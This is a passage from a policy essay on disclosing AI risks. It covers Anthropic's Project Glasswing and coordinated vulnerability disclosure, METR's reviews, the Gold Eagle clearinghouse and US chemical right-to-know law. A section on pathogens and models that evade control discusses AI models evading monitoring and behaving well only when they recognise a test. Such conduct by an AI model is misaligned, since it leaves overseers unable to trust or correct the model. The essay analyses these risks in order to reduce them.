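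The complaint about closeness is fair, but METR's ties to the industry did not keep it from bluntly criticising Anthropic's evidence in its October review. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, and the public would then not have known that METR disagreed with the company about its monitoring. The terms had improved by November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material, so readers could judge how much they were taking on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had included a similar statement.

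Government institutes don't share offices with the companies, but they need access to the next model as much as METR does. If an institute publishes something damaging, the company might provide its next model later or allow less time for tests. Outsiders would struggle to notice if this happened, or if an institute softened a report to avoid it.

### Evidence or verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that testers' verdicts would not be enough even if the testers were competent, honest and free from company interference. Cotra's argument starts from how little anyone knows about the risk of losing control of AI. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about it are too vague to verify or disprove. Evaluators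 therefore have no agreed standard for certifying a company and have to make contestable scientific judgements.

She concludes that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust them not to lie, but could judge the difficult questions for themselves. Rival companies would learn enough about one another's safety methods to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry could join the argument over standards, and they would weigh safety and speed differently because they stand to gain less from going fast. The evidence would also let the public tell good evaluators from friendly ones, since anyone can produce a confident verdict.

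Investors rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers. This works tolerably well because the accounting rules are public, the law requires the audit, and regulators inspect the auditors. Opinions on whether a model is misaligned have none of these safeguards, so a citizen reading one from METR lacks the reasons an investor has for trusting an auditor.

The best reply to Cotra is that evaluators would see less evidence if they had to publish it. Anthropic gave METR the full risk report because METR would keep parts of it private. If METR could use only evidence it could publish, it could not have used the withheld examples, and the public would still think better of Anthropic's monitoring than it should. A verdict based partly on private evidence can be more accurate than one based only on public evidence. In some cases, including the water case, publishing the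 evidence would itself be dangerous.

Cotra accepts part of this. She allows for redactions and limited staff time, and admits that the Hugging Face investigators published their methods but not their prompts or code. The remaining disagreement is about what a company may withhold and why. Safety is a good reason to withhold the steps of an attack, and a passable reason to keep a monitoring gap secret until the company has closed it. It is a poor reason to keep the gap secret afterwards, or to write "less than two" when the private estimate is nearly two. The reply also justifies hiding evidence only from the public, not from a second evaluator, who could read the same private material and publish a separate conclusion. If the two evaluators disagreed, outsiders would at least know that the evidence was open to dispute.

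### What a tester can certify

A tester can certify whether a particular version of a model, with particular safeguards on or off, did something in a test of a certain length. It can also report whether a company's public account matches its private one, as METR did, and whether a repair works. In the water case, AISI could rerun the attack after the software maker had fixed the chlorine controls and confirm that the attack no longer worked.

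Testing can't show that a model is unable to do something nobody thought to try. As in the federal review, testers who never hear about the replica plant may not think to attack one. If they then find no problem, the developer can't cite that result as evidence that it gave a warning.

A tester cannot accept a risk on behalf of the people exposed to it. Anthropic chose METR, so telling METR about a danger is more like telling a landlord's lawyer than telling the lawyer a tenant chose to receive notices for her. CAISI and AISI belong to governments that act for their citizens, but neither institute has the authority to accept a danger for those citizens or the power to refuse it. Telling an institute can still do much to meet the claim to protection of the people at risk, if the institute reports the flaw to someone who can fix it.

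If a citizen is to judge the release for herself, she needs a report she can read while the decision is still open. A developer could help by giving its testers enough time, dropping any right to veto what they publish, and waiting for their report before it releases the model. If the institute's report on the water model came out four weeks after the launch, as the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, she could read about the risk only after the company had decided to take it on her behalf.

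## Project Glasswing and warnings to those who can repair

A safety institute can confirm that the water attack works, but the maker of the chlorine software has to repair the flaw. Computer security has a long-standing routine for telling such people first, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and tells the public after a set delay. In April 2026 Anthropic extended this idea from single flaws to a whole model. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. The programme, Project Glasswing, has since produced a good deal of evidence about what happens when a developer goes first to the people who can make repairs.

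### How coordinated disclosure works

The routine has five steps:

1. A researcher, or increasingly an AI model, finds a suspected flaw.
2. Someone reproduces it to make sure it is real, and judges how serious it is.
3. The finder reports it privately to the maintainer, meaning the company or the volunteers who look after the code. If the maintainer doesn't answer, the finder can go through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
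4. The maintainer gets a fixed time to write a patch, by convention 90 days. If the patch comes sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after it, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, so that users have time to install it.
5. The finder publishes the details, usually under an identifier in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

Each delay protects some people and leaves others exposed. Checking spares maintainers false alarms, but until it ends, nobody who could fix a real flaw knows about it. The private period keeps the flaw from attackers who would learn of it from an announcement. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. But users can't take precautions against a flaw they haven't heard of, so they are unprotected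 if an attacker has already found it.

The disclosure deadline protects users from a maintainer who would rather do nothing, but if it runs out before there is a patch, attackers learn of a flaw that users can't yet fix. Waiting to publish details after a patch protects people who are slow to update. However, attackers can still compare the old and new code to see what changed, and users who don't know why the update matters may put it off.

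AI developers disagree about how long maintainers should have before a flaw is disclosed. OpenAI leaves its timelines open-ended by default because it expects AI to find more complex bugs that take longer to resolve. Anthropic is shortening its deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day deadline for anything it reports before 1 January 2027. After that, maintainers will get 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic may add 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress, and it will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch.

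The case for shorter deadlines is that, with AI, each passing week makes it more likely that someone else has found the same flaw. But maintainers may not be able to keep up. Mosk looked at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, had reported to the companies that later joined Glasswing. Before those companies had the model, they fixed only 28% of the flaws within 90 days. At that pace, most flaws would be published unpatched under a 30-day deadline. Volunteers sometimes move faster. Anthropic found in May that serious bugs discovered by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, though that average necessarily excludes bugs that hadn't been patched.

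### Who got the model

Anthropic announced the model and the programme together on 7 April, so the public learned of the model while only the partners could use it. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Some had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name. It promised free use of the model worth up to $100 million, and $4 million for open-source security groups. IBM joined in May.

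On 2 June Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group had few members from several industries, including power, water and healthcare. So for its first eight weeks the programme offered little to the people who run water plants. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people.

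Many capable defenders still had no access. Companies in China and Russia, or majority-owned from either country, could not join because Anthropic already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers, who find a large share of the world's software flaws, were also excluded. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that the programme also left out most financial supervisors. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the best available tools.

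According to Quartz (2026), partners had to keep their findings inside the programme for the first few weeks. Taken literally, that rule would have stopped a bank that found a flaw in widely used software from warning a bank outside the programme. Tech Brew reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality. In May the company changed the terms, and partners may now tell regulators, maintainers and the public if they follow the usual disclosure norms. Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic's chief executive that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others", according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

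Gottheimer was right about this. If a developer warns people who can make repairs so that they can protect everyone at risk, it can't also forbid them to do so.

### What they found and what got fixed

Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs of all kinds in its most important systems. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

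Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. It publishes a running count of those findings, and Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
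| Flaws reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms had checked only about a sixth of the models' candidates, but they confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. Some patches may be missing from the count, and many reports were recent. Even so, the company says that its partners have confirmed many more bugs than it has been able to report, and that the pace of the work now depends on people rather than models.

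Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need time to write patches. Under the capacity criterion, this is a reason to wait, since a volunteer with 40 unread reports can't do much about the next one. Sending her all 40 on the same day would set 40 deadlines she could not meet, and would leave her users worse off than if the reports had come in order of severity. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace with the maintainer first and to include a suggested patch where it can. That seems right, because a company that tells maintainers about flaws so that they can repair them should also help with the repairs when it finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

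### A public record of private warnings

Private warnings are hard for outsiders to check. A company could keep a flaw secret, or later claim to have found it earlier than it did. Anthropic addresses this with a ledger of hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from documents. Anyone who has a document can compute its hash again, but nobody can work back from the hash to the document, and changing a single letter of the document produces a different hash.

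For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes the hash of a file that names the software, describes the flaw and gives the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes three stages of disclosure. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw, the public also sees its severity. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the file, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. The ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Anthropic has promised never to remove an entry, though it can mark one as withdrawn.

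Outsiders can therefore hold the company to its own deadlines. In June the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic hadn't revealed ten findings that had passed the 90-day mark. The company has since published details of many flaws, and in November it lowered three of its totals after finding duplicates. But outsiders can't tell from the ledger whether it is complete, because a finding that Anthropic never entered leaves no gap. The dates also come from the company's own records. The ledger doesn't cover the flaws that partners found in their own products, which are most of the serious ones.

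The same method would work in the water case. The developer could publish a hash of its test report on the day it warned the software maker. After the repair, a resident (more realistically, a journalist) could confirm what the developer had known and when.

### Mosk's study of the partners

The best evidence on whether the programme made software safer comes from the economist Thomas Mosk, who used public records of flaws disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026. Mosk compared 13 companies with access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese companies. The Chinese companies were a useful comparison group because none could have joined, whereas other companies might have got the model in June. The method assumes that, without the programme, disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate in both groups. Mosk found no significant divergence between the groups before the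 partners got access, and no effect when he tested a pretend launch a year earlier.

The partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese companies, or about 36 extra flaws per company per month. Disclosures of the most damaging kinds of flaws rose slightly more. The partners' own security teams went from publishing about four of their own finds per company each month to 32, so the model evidently found flaws the companies had missed.

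The comparison with China probably overstates the model's benefit, because Chinese companies also had weaker AI tools of other kinds and disclose under stricter rules. Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large companies from elsewhere, which could use the best public American models. Up to May, before any of those companies could have joined the expansion, the partners' disclosures rose by about 40% more than theirs, though this estimate is less certain. The restricted model's true benefit over the public ones may be nearer to 40%, but two months is a short time to judge.

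Attackers don't seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures. Before the launch, they exploited about 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies, mainly because a smaller proportion of the flaws were already under attack when they were published. The number of exploited flaws did not change, but the partners published many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", and can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

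The programme also affected people it left out. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the drop may continue an earlier trend. Still, the researchers kept working, and their move to other code probably brought some protection to software the model hadn't reached.

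The excluded countries fared worse. Mosk compares Anthropic's rule to an export control set by a private company, because it left Chinese and Russian firms to look for flaws with weaker models. Their customers, including those abroad, remain exposed to any flaws those models miss.

Mosk can see only the flaws that companies disclose. The extra disclosures come to roughly 470 a month across all 13 companies, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws the programme found in its first weeks. The partners fixed reported flaws as fast as before, but that finding covers only flaws they fixed and published, so there could still be a large backlog. The study also measures when companies issue patches, not when users install them, which could be months later at a water plant that can't easily stop dosing chlorine to update a computer.

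### Pathogens and models that evade control

Coordinated disclosure works for software because one party can repair the flaw, the repair can remove it completely, and the details are nearly harmless once everyone has installed the patch. Other AI hazards lack some or all of these features.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., June 2024), written when AI models were much weaker, proposed extending coordinated disclosure to any dangerous ability of a model. Developers and other finders would report the ability to a coordinator inside the US government, which would pass serious cases to defenders, such as agencies and companies able to respond. The defenders would get as much time as possible before the public heard. In one example, a developer finds a hacking ability before release, and the government uses it to secure critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing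 is similar to that example, except that the developer did the coordinating itself.

Their other example is an open-source biological design tool that becomes much better at designing pathogens. The analogy is weaker here, because if a developer finds that its model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, no one is in the maintainer's position. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for the relevant sequences, health agencies could watch for outbreaks, and drug makers could start on a vaccine, but each would cover only part of the danger. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

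The recipe would still be dangerous after all of this, so no deadline should end in its publication. A Glasswing for biology would also help defenders less. A model that can find a flaw in a program can often write the patch, but a model that can design a virus may be of little use in stopping one. The nearest thing to a patch is for the developer to withhold the model or train it to refuse. A deadline should therefore press the developer to announce that the model has the ability and what has been done about it. Withholding or retraining the open-source tool would not stop people who have already downloaded it from using it.

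When a model evades its makers' control, by contrast, the company that finds the problem is also the one that must repair it, so a private report changes nothing. Outsiders who could reduce the harm include customers who let the model act on their computers, owners of systems it might break into, and rivals who train their models in similar ways. The company can train the model further or monitor it more closely, but nobody can be sure the repair has worked, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The company can also easily extend any deadline it sets for itself.

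There is also less reason for secrecy here, because knowing that a model tries to evade its monitors is of little use to a criminal. The company would still have reason to withhold monitoring gaps it has not yet closed.

| | A flaw in software | A model that can help make a pathogen | A model that can evade control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repair it | The maintainer | The developer; DNA suppliers, health agencies and drug makers in part | The developer; customers who run the model can limit it |
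| The repair | A patch that anyone can test | Refusals, screening of DNA orders, vaccines | Retraining and monitoring, with no reliable test |
| When to publish details | Some weeks after the patch | The method never, the ability soon | Mostly at once, monitoring gaps once closed |
| Whom a deadline presses | The maintainer | The developer | The developer, if an outsider sets the date |

O'Brien and colleagues saw part of this problem. They warned that no agency was clearly responsible for emerging risks specific to AI, such as deception or models acting on their own, so a coordinator would have had nobody to receive reports about them.

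### The government clearinghouse

The US government now has a coordinator, but only for software flaws. The June executive order told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing companies. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it and that officials plan to use models including Mythos to look for flaws. According to the law firm Steptoe, anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they like, through a Carnegie Mellon website, which later publishes the flaw and a suggested fix.

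Gold Eagle could be very useful in the water case, because the developer may not know which plants run the chlorine software and the government could find out. But it can't order anyone to fix anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. Reporting the flaw to Gold Eagle also doesn't count as telling the software maker, so the developer still has to do that if the report gets stuck at the clearinghouse.

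Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought that the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Luta Security, a vulnerability disclosure consultancy, raises the more serious objection that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "bug jackpot" for any hacker who gets in. The worry is plausible, since someone broke into systems at the Treasury's own financial crimes unit in late November, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026), though nobody has reported a breach of Gold Eagle.

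Companies may also hold back reports of flaws because, as the former government security chief Shane Barney says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, it is unclear what legal protection they get when they volunteer one. China instead makes reporting compulsory. Since 2021 it has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, which also gives the government a list of unpatched flaws that its own hackers could use. An American clearinghouse presents the same temptation to exploit flaws, which is a good reason to publish how long it may keep one secret.

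### Reports about the AI systems themselves

When the flaw is in an AI model, its developers are the ones who can repair it. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so a person who finds one should tell several rival companies. Anthropic's early proposal *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process, modelled on the one for software, by which developers could disclose such risks to each other.

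Reporting of AI flaws is still disorganized. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Many researchers they spoke to didn't know the systems existed. Only three accept anonymous reports, and the systems ask for between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a researcher who finds a trick that works on five models may have to fill in five different forms.

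Longpre and colleagues, advised by 49 experts including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, built a form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. It accepts reports of hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, which most incident laws don't cover. The developer in the water case could use such a form to tell other AI companies to test for the same attack. But sending a dangerous method to many recipients makes a leak more likely, so a report to rivals should leave out whatever they don't need to run the test.

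### Choosing the recipients

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it to whoever maintains the code. Anthropic, by contrast, had to choose recipients because it was handing out a tool for finding flaws, which any organisation with software could have used. The companies it picked had a commercial advantage over those it didn't.

Some launch partners also had ties to Anthropic. Amazon and Google were among its largest investors and supplied much of its computing power, and Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest billions. Those ties don't show that Anthropic played favourites. A neutral official trying to protect the most people would surely have put Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon near the top of any list, and Google and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's. The choices lower on the list are more open to doubt. CrowdStrike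 and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, but Mosk lists nine other large security vendors that were not. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as how quickly a company could start or how well it guarded its systems, but it didn't publish a comparison that would let rejected competitors check those reasons.

The June expansion is even harder to judge because Anthropic gave a criterion but no names. Publishing the names might help thieves, but Anthropic had named its launch partners, so it evidently thought that risk tolerable for large companies.

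A government could choose the recipients instead, but the administration's secret list of trusted partners gives outsiders less to check than Anthropic's did. An independent coordinator with no products to sell would be better placed to judge, but it would take time to set up, and Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. It may be most practical for the developer to pick the first recipients quickly, using published criteria, and for an outside body to hear appeals and report on the choices afterwards. The need for such an arrangement is growing because several companies now make these decisions. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in early September Google limited a hacking model to vetted defenders, the same week OpenAI gave its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for cyber ability.

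Size is also a poor criterion for some hazards. A small company whose chlorine software runs 200 town water plants would fall far short of the 100 million people that Anthropic estimated for most of its new partners. If the company's code is closed, Anthropic's disclosure policy would cover a flaw in the code only if Anthropic had permission to do security research on it. The developer in the water case could warn that company without a partner list or a disclosure policy, as long as it had the company's address.

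## The US chemical right-to-know law and warnings to neighbours

Project Glasswing went first to organisations that could repair software, and the people who depended on that software heard only what the general public heard. American chemical law requires more disclosure to the people at risk. Since 1986 factories have had to tell local officials, fire departments and the public which dangerous substances they keep and release. In 1999 Congress had to decide whether neighbours should also be able to look up online how many people an accident at each plant might reach.

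### From Bhopal to the 1986 Act

In December 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a pesticide ingredient, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, counts more than 2,500 dead and over 200,000 injured, and later estimates of the deaths are much higher. Most people around the plant did not know what it stored. Many ran when the gas came and so breathed in more of it. Lying low with a wet cloth over the face would have given them some protection.

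Nine months later another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, leaked a different pesticide ingredient, and more than 150 people needed medical attention. According to EPA's *25 Years of EPCRA*, an anniversary page from the Environmental Protection Agency, the two accidents led Congress to pass the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. EPA's *What is EPCRA?* lists the main duties:

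| What a plant must report | Who hears |
|---|---|
| Large stores of extremely hazardous substances | The local emergency planning committee, which writes a response plan with the plant's help, and the state commission that oversees it |
| An accidental release above a set amount | State and local officials at once; the public can read the written follow-up |
| Hazardous chemicals on the site, with their properties and health effects | The state commission, the local committee and the local fire department |
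| The year's releases of more than 600 toxic chemicals | The EPA, which publishes them in a register called the Toxics Release Inventory |

Most of these reports go to people who need them for their work. A fire crew that knows a burning warehouse holds sodium will not spray water on it. For the same reason, Congress required in 2018 that water suppliers be told promptly of spills that could reach their source and be able to see which hazardous chemicals plants store. A supplier warned of a spill can close its intake, which its customers cannot do.

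The register is different because the EPA publishes it for anyone to read. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, describe how a few members of Congress and their staff added it to the law at the last minute. The EPA and most environmental groups took little interest, since publishing figures seemed weak beside legal limits on pollution. The sponsors argued that people had a right to know about toxic pollution where they lived or worked, and that companies already had the figures. Outsiders had little idea how much pollution there was. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry put 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and by his account "industry went haywire". The companies' first reports came to 2.7 billion pounds.

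Plants may keep a chemical's exact identity out of most reports as a trade secret, but only if they submit evidence for the claim to the EPA. A company that redacts its safety framework under California's AI act doesn't have to justify the redaction to any official in advance.

### Worst-case scenarios and the reading rooms

The register covers everyday pollution, which is mostly lawful, and neighbours cannot use it to judge the chance of another Bhopal. To address accidents, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to make plants with large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals file risk management plans. Each plan had to include a worst-case scenario. The plant assumed that its largest tank released all its contents in unfavourable weather, calculated how far the harm would reach, and estimated how many people lived within that distance. The law required the plans to be public, and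 the EPA designed an electronic form so that it could put them online.

Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) explains that the FBI objected to posting the scenarios online because it feared that anyone in the world could anonymously search more than 15,000 plans for a plant to attack. House Committee on Commerce's *Internet Posting of Chemical "Worst Case" Scenarios* (1999) records a February hearing on the question. Fred Upton, one of the two chairmen, supported communities' right to know but said that posting the scenarios would provide "a roadmap for terrorists". Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, had argued earlier that they would not give terrorists a blueprint, because the plans left out tank locations and security systems. He added that companies and others had reported more than 38,000 chemical fires, spills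 and explosions in 1997.

Brown was right that a single scenario gave an attacker little. The full collection was dangerous because an attacker could have sorted it by the number of people within reach of each plant. The EPA later counted 123 plants that could each threaten more than a million people in the worst case. Neighbours need only the entry for the plant near them.

Congress reached a compromise in August 1999. The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) exempted the scenarios from freedom of information requests for a year while the government weighed the risk of terrorism against the benefits of openness. The government then had to let any member of the public see paper copies for a limited number of plants. Officials who leaked the scenarios faced fines of up to $1 million a year in total, but a plant could publish its own, and officials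 could then share that plant's scenarios too. Most plants also had to hold a public meeting within 180 days to explain to their neighbours what the plan meant locally, and to certify to the FBI that they had done so.

The rules that followed set up more than 50 reading rooms in federal buildings. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* describes how they work now. A visitor shows photo identification, signs in, and may read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus every plant that could affect the district where she lives or works. She may take notes but may not make copies. Anyone can also type an address into an EPA website and learn whether an accident at one or more plants might affect it, though the website doesn't name the plants.

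Reading rooms are a sensible way to withhold the database while still informing people who live near the hazard, but they are inconvenient. Some require several days' notice, and some states have no reading room. The government found in a 2000 assessment that easy access affects whether people use such information, so it knew that fewer neighbours would read the scenarios on paper than online.

Officials have kept changing the rules since. In 2003 the EPA proposed to strip worst-case details from the plans' summaries as well, according to ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* (2003). According to the Office of Management and Budget, the EPA expanded the plant rules in 2017, partly repealed them in 2019 and expanded them again in 2024. The 2024 version would have let people who live or work within six miles of a plant's fence ask the company directly for information about its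 chemicals, in several languages. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to cancel that right and provide limited information through a website instead, according to its *Fact Sheet*. By July that website was offline, according to the EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, and the agency had not issued a final rule.

The EPA defends the proposal partly by arguing that data may not show that the 2024 requirements would prevent accidents. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, replies in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that the agency's accident figures predate the new rules, and that 335 accidents from 2014 to 2023 had effects beyond the plant. This disagreement is about prevention, but neighbours may have a claim to the information even if it prevents no accidents.

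### What publication changed

Manufacturers' reported toxic releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, and many people credited the register. Two studies suggest that investors played a part. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when the EPA first published the figures in June 1989, newspapers were more likely to write about companies with larger releases, and the companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut emissions more than others in their industry.

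The share-price evidence is weaker than it looks because the news about all the companies came out on the same day. If something else moved the market that day, it moved their shares together, so the price falls are not independent evidence. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, corrected for this and found no significant fall for petroleum companies. That result makes Hamilton's average for all industries less certain but doesn't overturn it.

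Bui also found that much of the fall in the refineries' toxic emissions was a by-product of ordinary rules on other air pollutants. Toxic emissions were also lower in states that set their own goals for them. Bui thinks the register most probably worked by giving state and local governments figures to act on. Nobody can test its effect directly, because no one tracked toxic emissions before it existed.

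The EPA relied on a different comparison when it defended the 2000 rules. Plants that the press had named as the worst polluters cut their releases more than other plants did, and so did plants with fairly low emissions that got bad press. Part of the extra reduction would have happened anyway, because a plant named for an unusually bad year will tend to report lower releases the next year.

Graham and Miller cite research that attributed half of the reported reductions in waste from 1991 to 1994 to changes in how companies classified or estimated it, not to actual cuts. Companies report pounds of each chemical without adjusting for how poisonous it is, so an executive could get off the list of top polluters by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one that was just as harmful. The decline also slowed, with releases falling by 37% in the first five years and by only 10% in the next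 five.

The figures can be far off without anyone noticing. From 2016 Boeing reported sharply rising releases of chromium compounds, which can cause cancer, from a plant in Portland, Oregon, reaching 5,556 pounds in 2017. The EPA asked the company whether its data were accurate and accepted its answer. In 2021 the news organisation ProPublica found that Boeing had counted materials that stayed on its planes or in its filters, and that the true amount was tiny. ProPublica then asked 200 facilities with apparently high cancer risks to check their reports. Of the 109 that answered, 29% found errors.

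Publicity probably explains some of the 46% fall in pollution, but far from all of it. Evidence that neighbours responded is mixed. Bui and a colleague found no significant effect of reported releases on house prices in Massachusetts, while the economist Sanders concludes that later additions to the register did change households' beliefs about local pollution. Local newspapers also matter. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions.

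Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, gives a reason for disclosure programmes that doesn't depend on these results. People believe they have a right to know about pollution from others that might affect them, and disclosure respects that belief. The register's sponsors made the same appeal to the people living near the plants. But the people who most plausibly made companies change were investors, reporters and state officials, many of whom lived far from any plant.

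### Those who would be harmed and those who can act

That history shows how the exposure criterion, which favours disclosure to the neighbours, differs from the capacity criterion, which favours whoever can reduce the harm. Three cases show where each criterion fails.

Suppose a man on a ventilator lives in a nursing home half a mile from a chlorine tank. He can't run, or even close a window. Under the capacity criterion, the plant should warn the home's manager, who can seal the rooms and arrange ambulances, but has no reason to tell the man. Yet doctors tell patients about diseases they can't cure, and most patients want them to, because someone who can't change the outcome can still decide how to spend her time and whom to see. The man might want to move to another home, complain to the council, or just know. He has a claim to the information, though he can decline it. The plant doesn't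 have to send someone to his bedside, as long as he or a person he trusts can easily find out.

Suppose a chemical plant in Texas has a tank with a safety valve made by a company in Ohio, and the company could replace the valve. Under the exposure criterion, the plant has no reason to call the company, because nobody there is at risk. The capacity criterion correctly gives the plant a reason to call, but it needs a limit. A billionaire could pay to remove chlorine gas from every plant in the country, but plants have no duty to warn him. The people worth warning are those who can do something specific at a reasonable cost and would probably do it.

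The capacity criterion is hardest to apply when people can act only together. None of the five thousand people who live near the tank could make the plant change anything alone, but together they could elect a council that refuses to let it expand. If the plant applied the criterion to each person separately, it would tell nobody. That would be a mistake, because sharing the information is part of what gives them the power to act. The plant should therefore tell enough of them at about the same time, in a form they can pass on.

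The reading rooms do worst on this last test. A determined resident can learn what she needs, and she may repeat it, since the 1999 restrictions apply only to officials and others who received the data for official or research use. But she can't bring a copy to a town meeting, so her neighbours have to rely on her notes. ProPublica's map of cancer risks shows how people can use a document they are able to share. After it appeared, more than a thousand people in or near the affected areas wrote in, and some of them circulated petitions, packed town halls and applied for money to monitor the air.

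As in the water case, the two criteria conflict less than they seem to, because exposure to a risk mostly determines who is owed a warning, while capacity to act on it mostly determines who should be warned first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped to shape the state's AI act, similarly recommends notifying those who can fix a security flaw in AI before disclosing it more widely. A company that warns the valve maker in March can still tell the neighbours in June, and it needs a reason if it never tells them.

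### What neighbours can do with a warning

The simplest use of a warning is to prepare for an accident. Over the Memorial Day weekend of 2026, a chemical tank near Los Angeles was at risk of exploding, and 50,000 residents and more than 20 schools had to evacuate, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk* (2026). A head teacher who already knew about the tank could have arranged evacuation buses in advance, and a single sheet of instructions could have helped people in Bhopal.

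Moving away helps only neighbours who can afford it, and the plant then has to warn the next tenant, who takes on the same risk. Protest is open to more people, but it takes time and usually an organiser. Consent is the most doubtful use of the information. Someone who knowingly buys a house beside a refinery because it is cheap has in some sense accepted the risk, but a family that can't afford to live anywhere else has mostly just been told about it. That family could still use the information to demand a siren or a safer tank.

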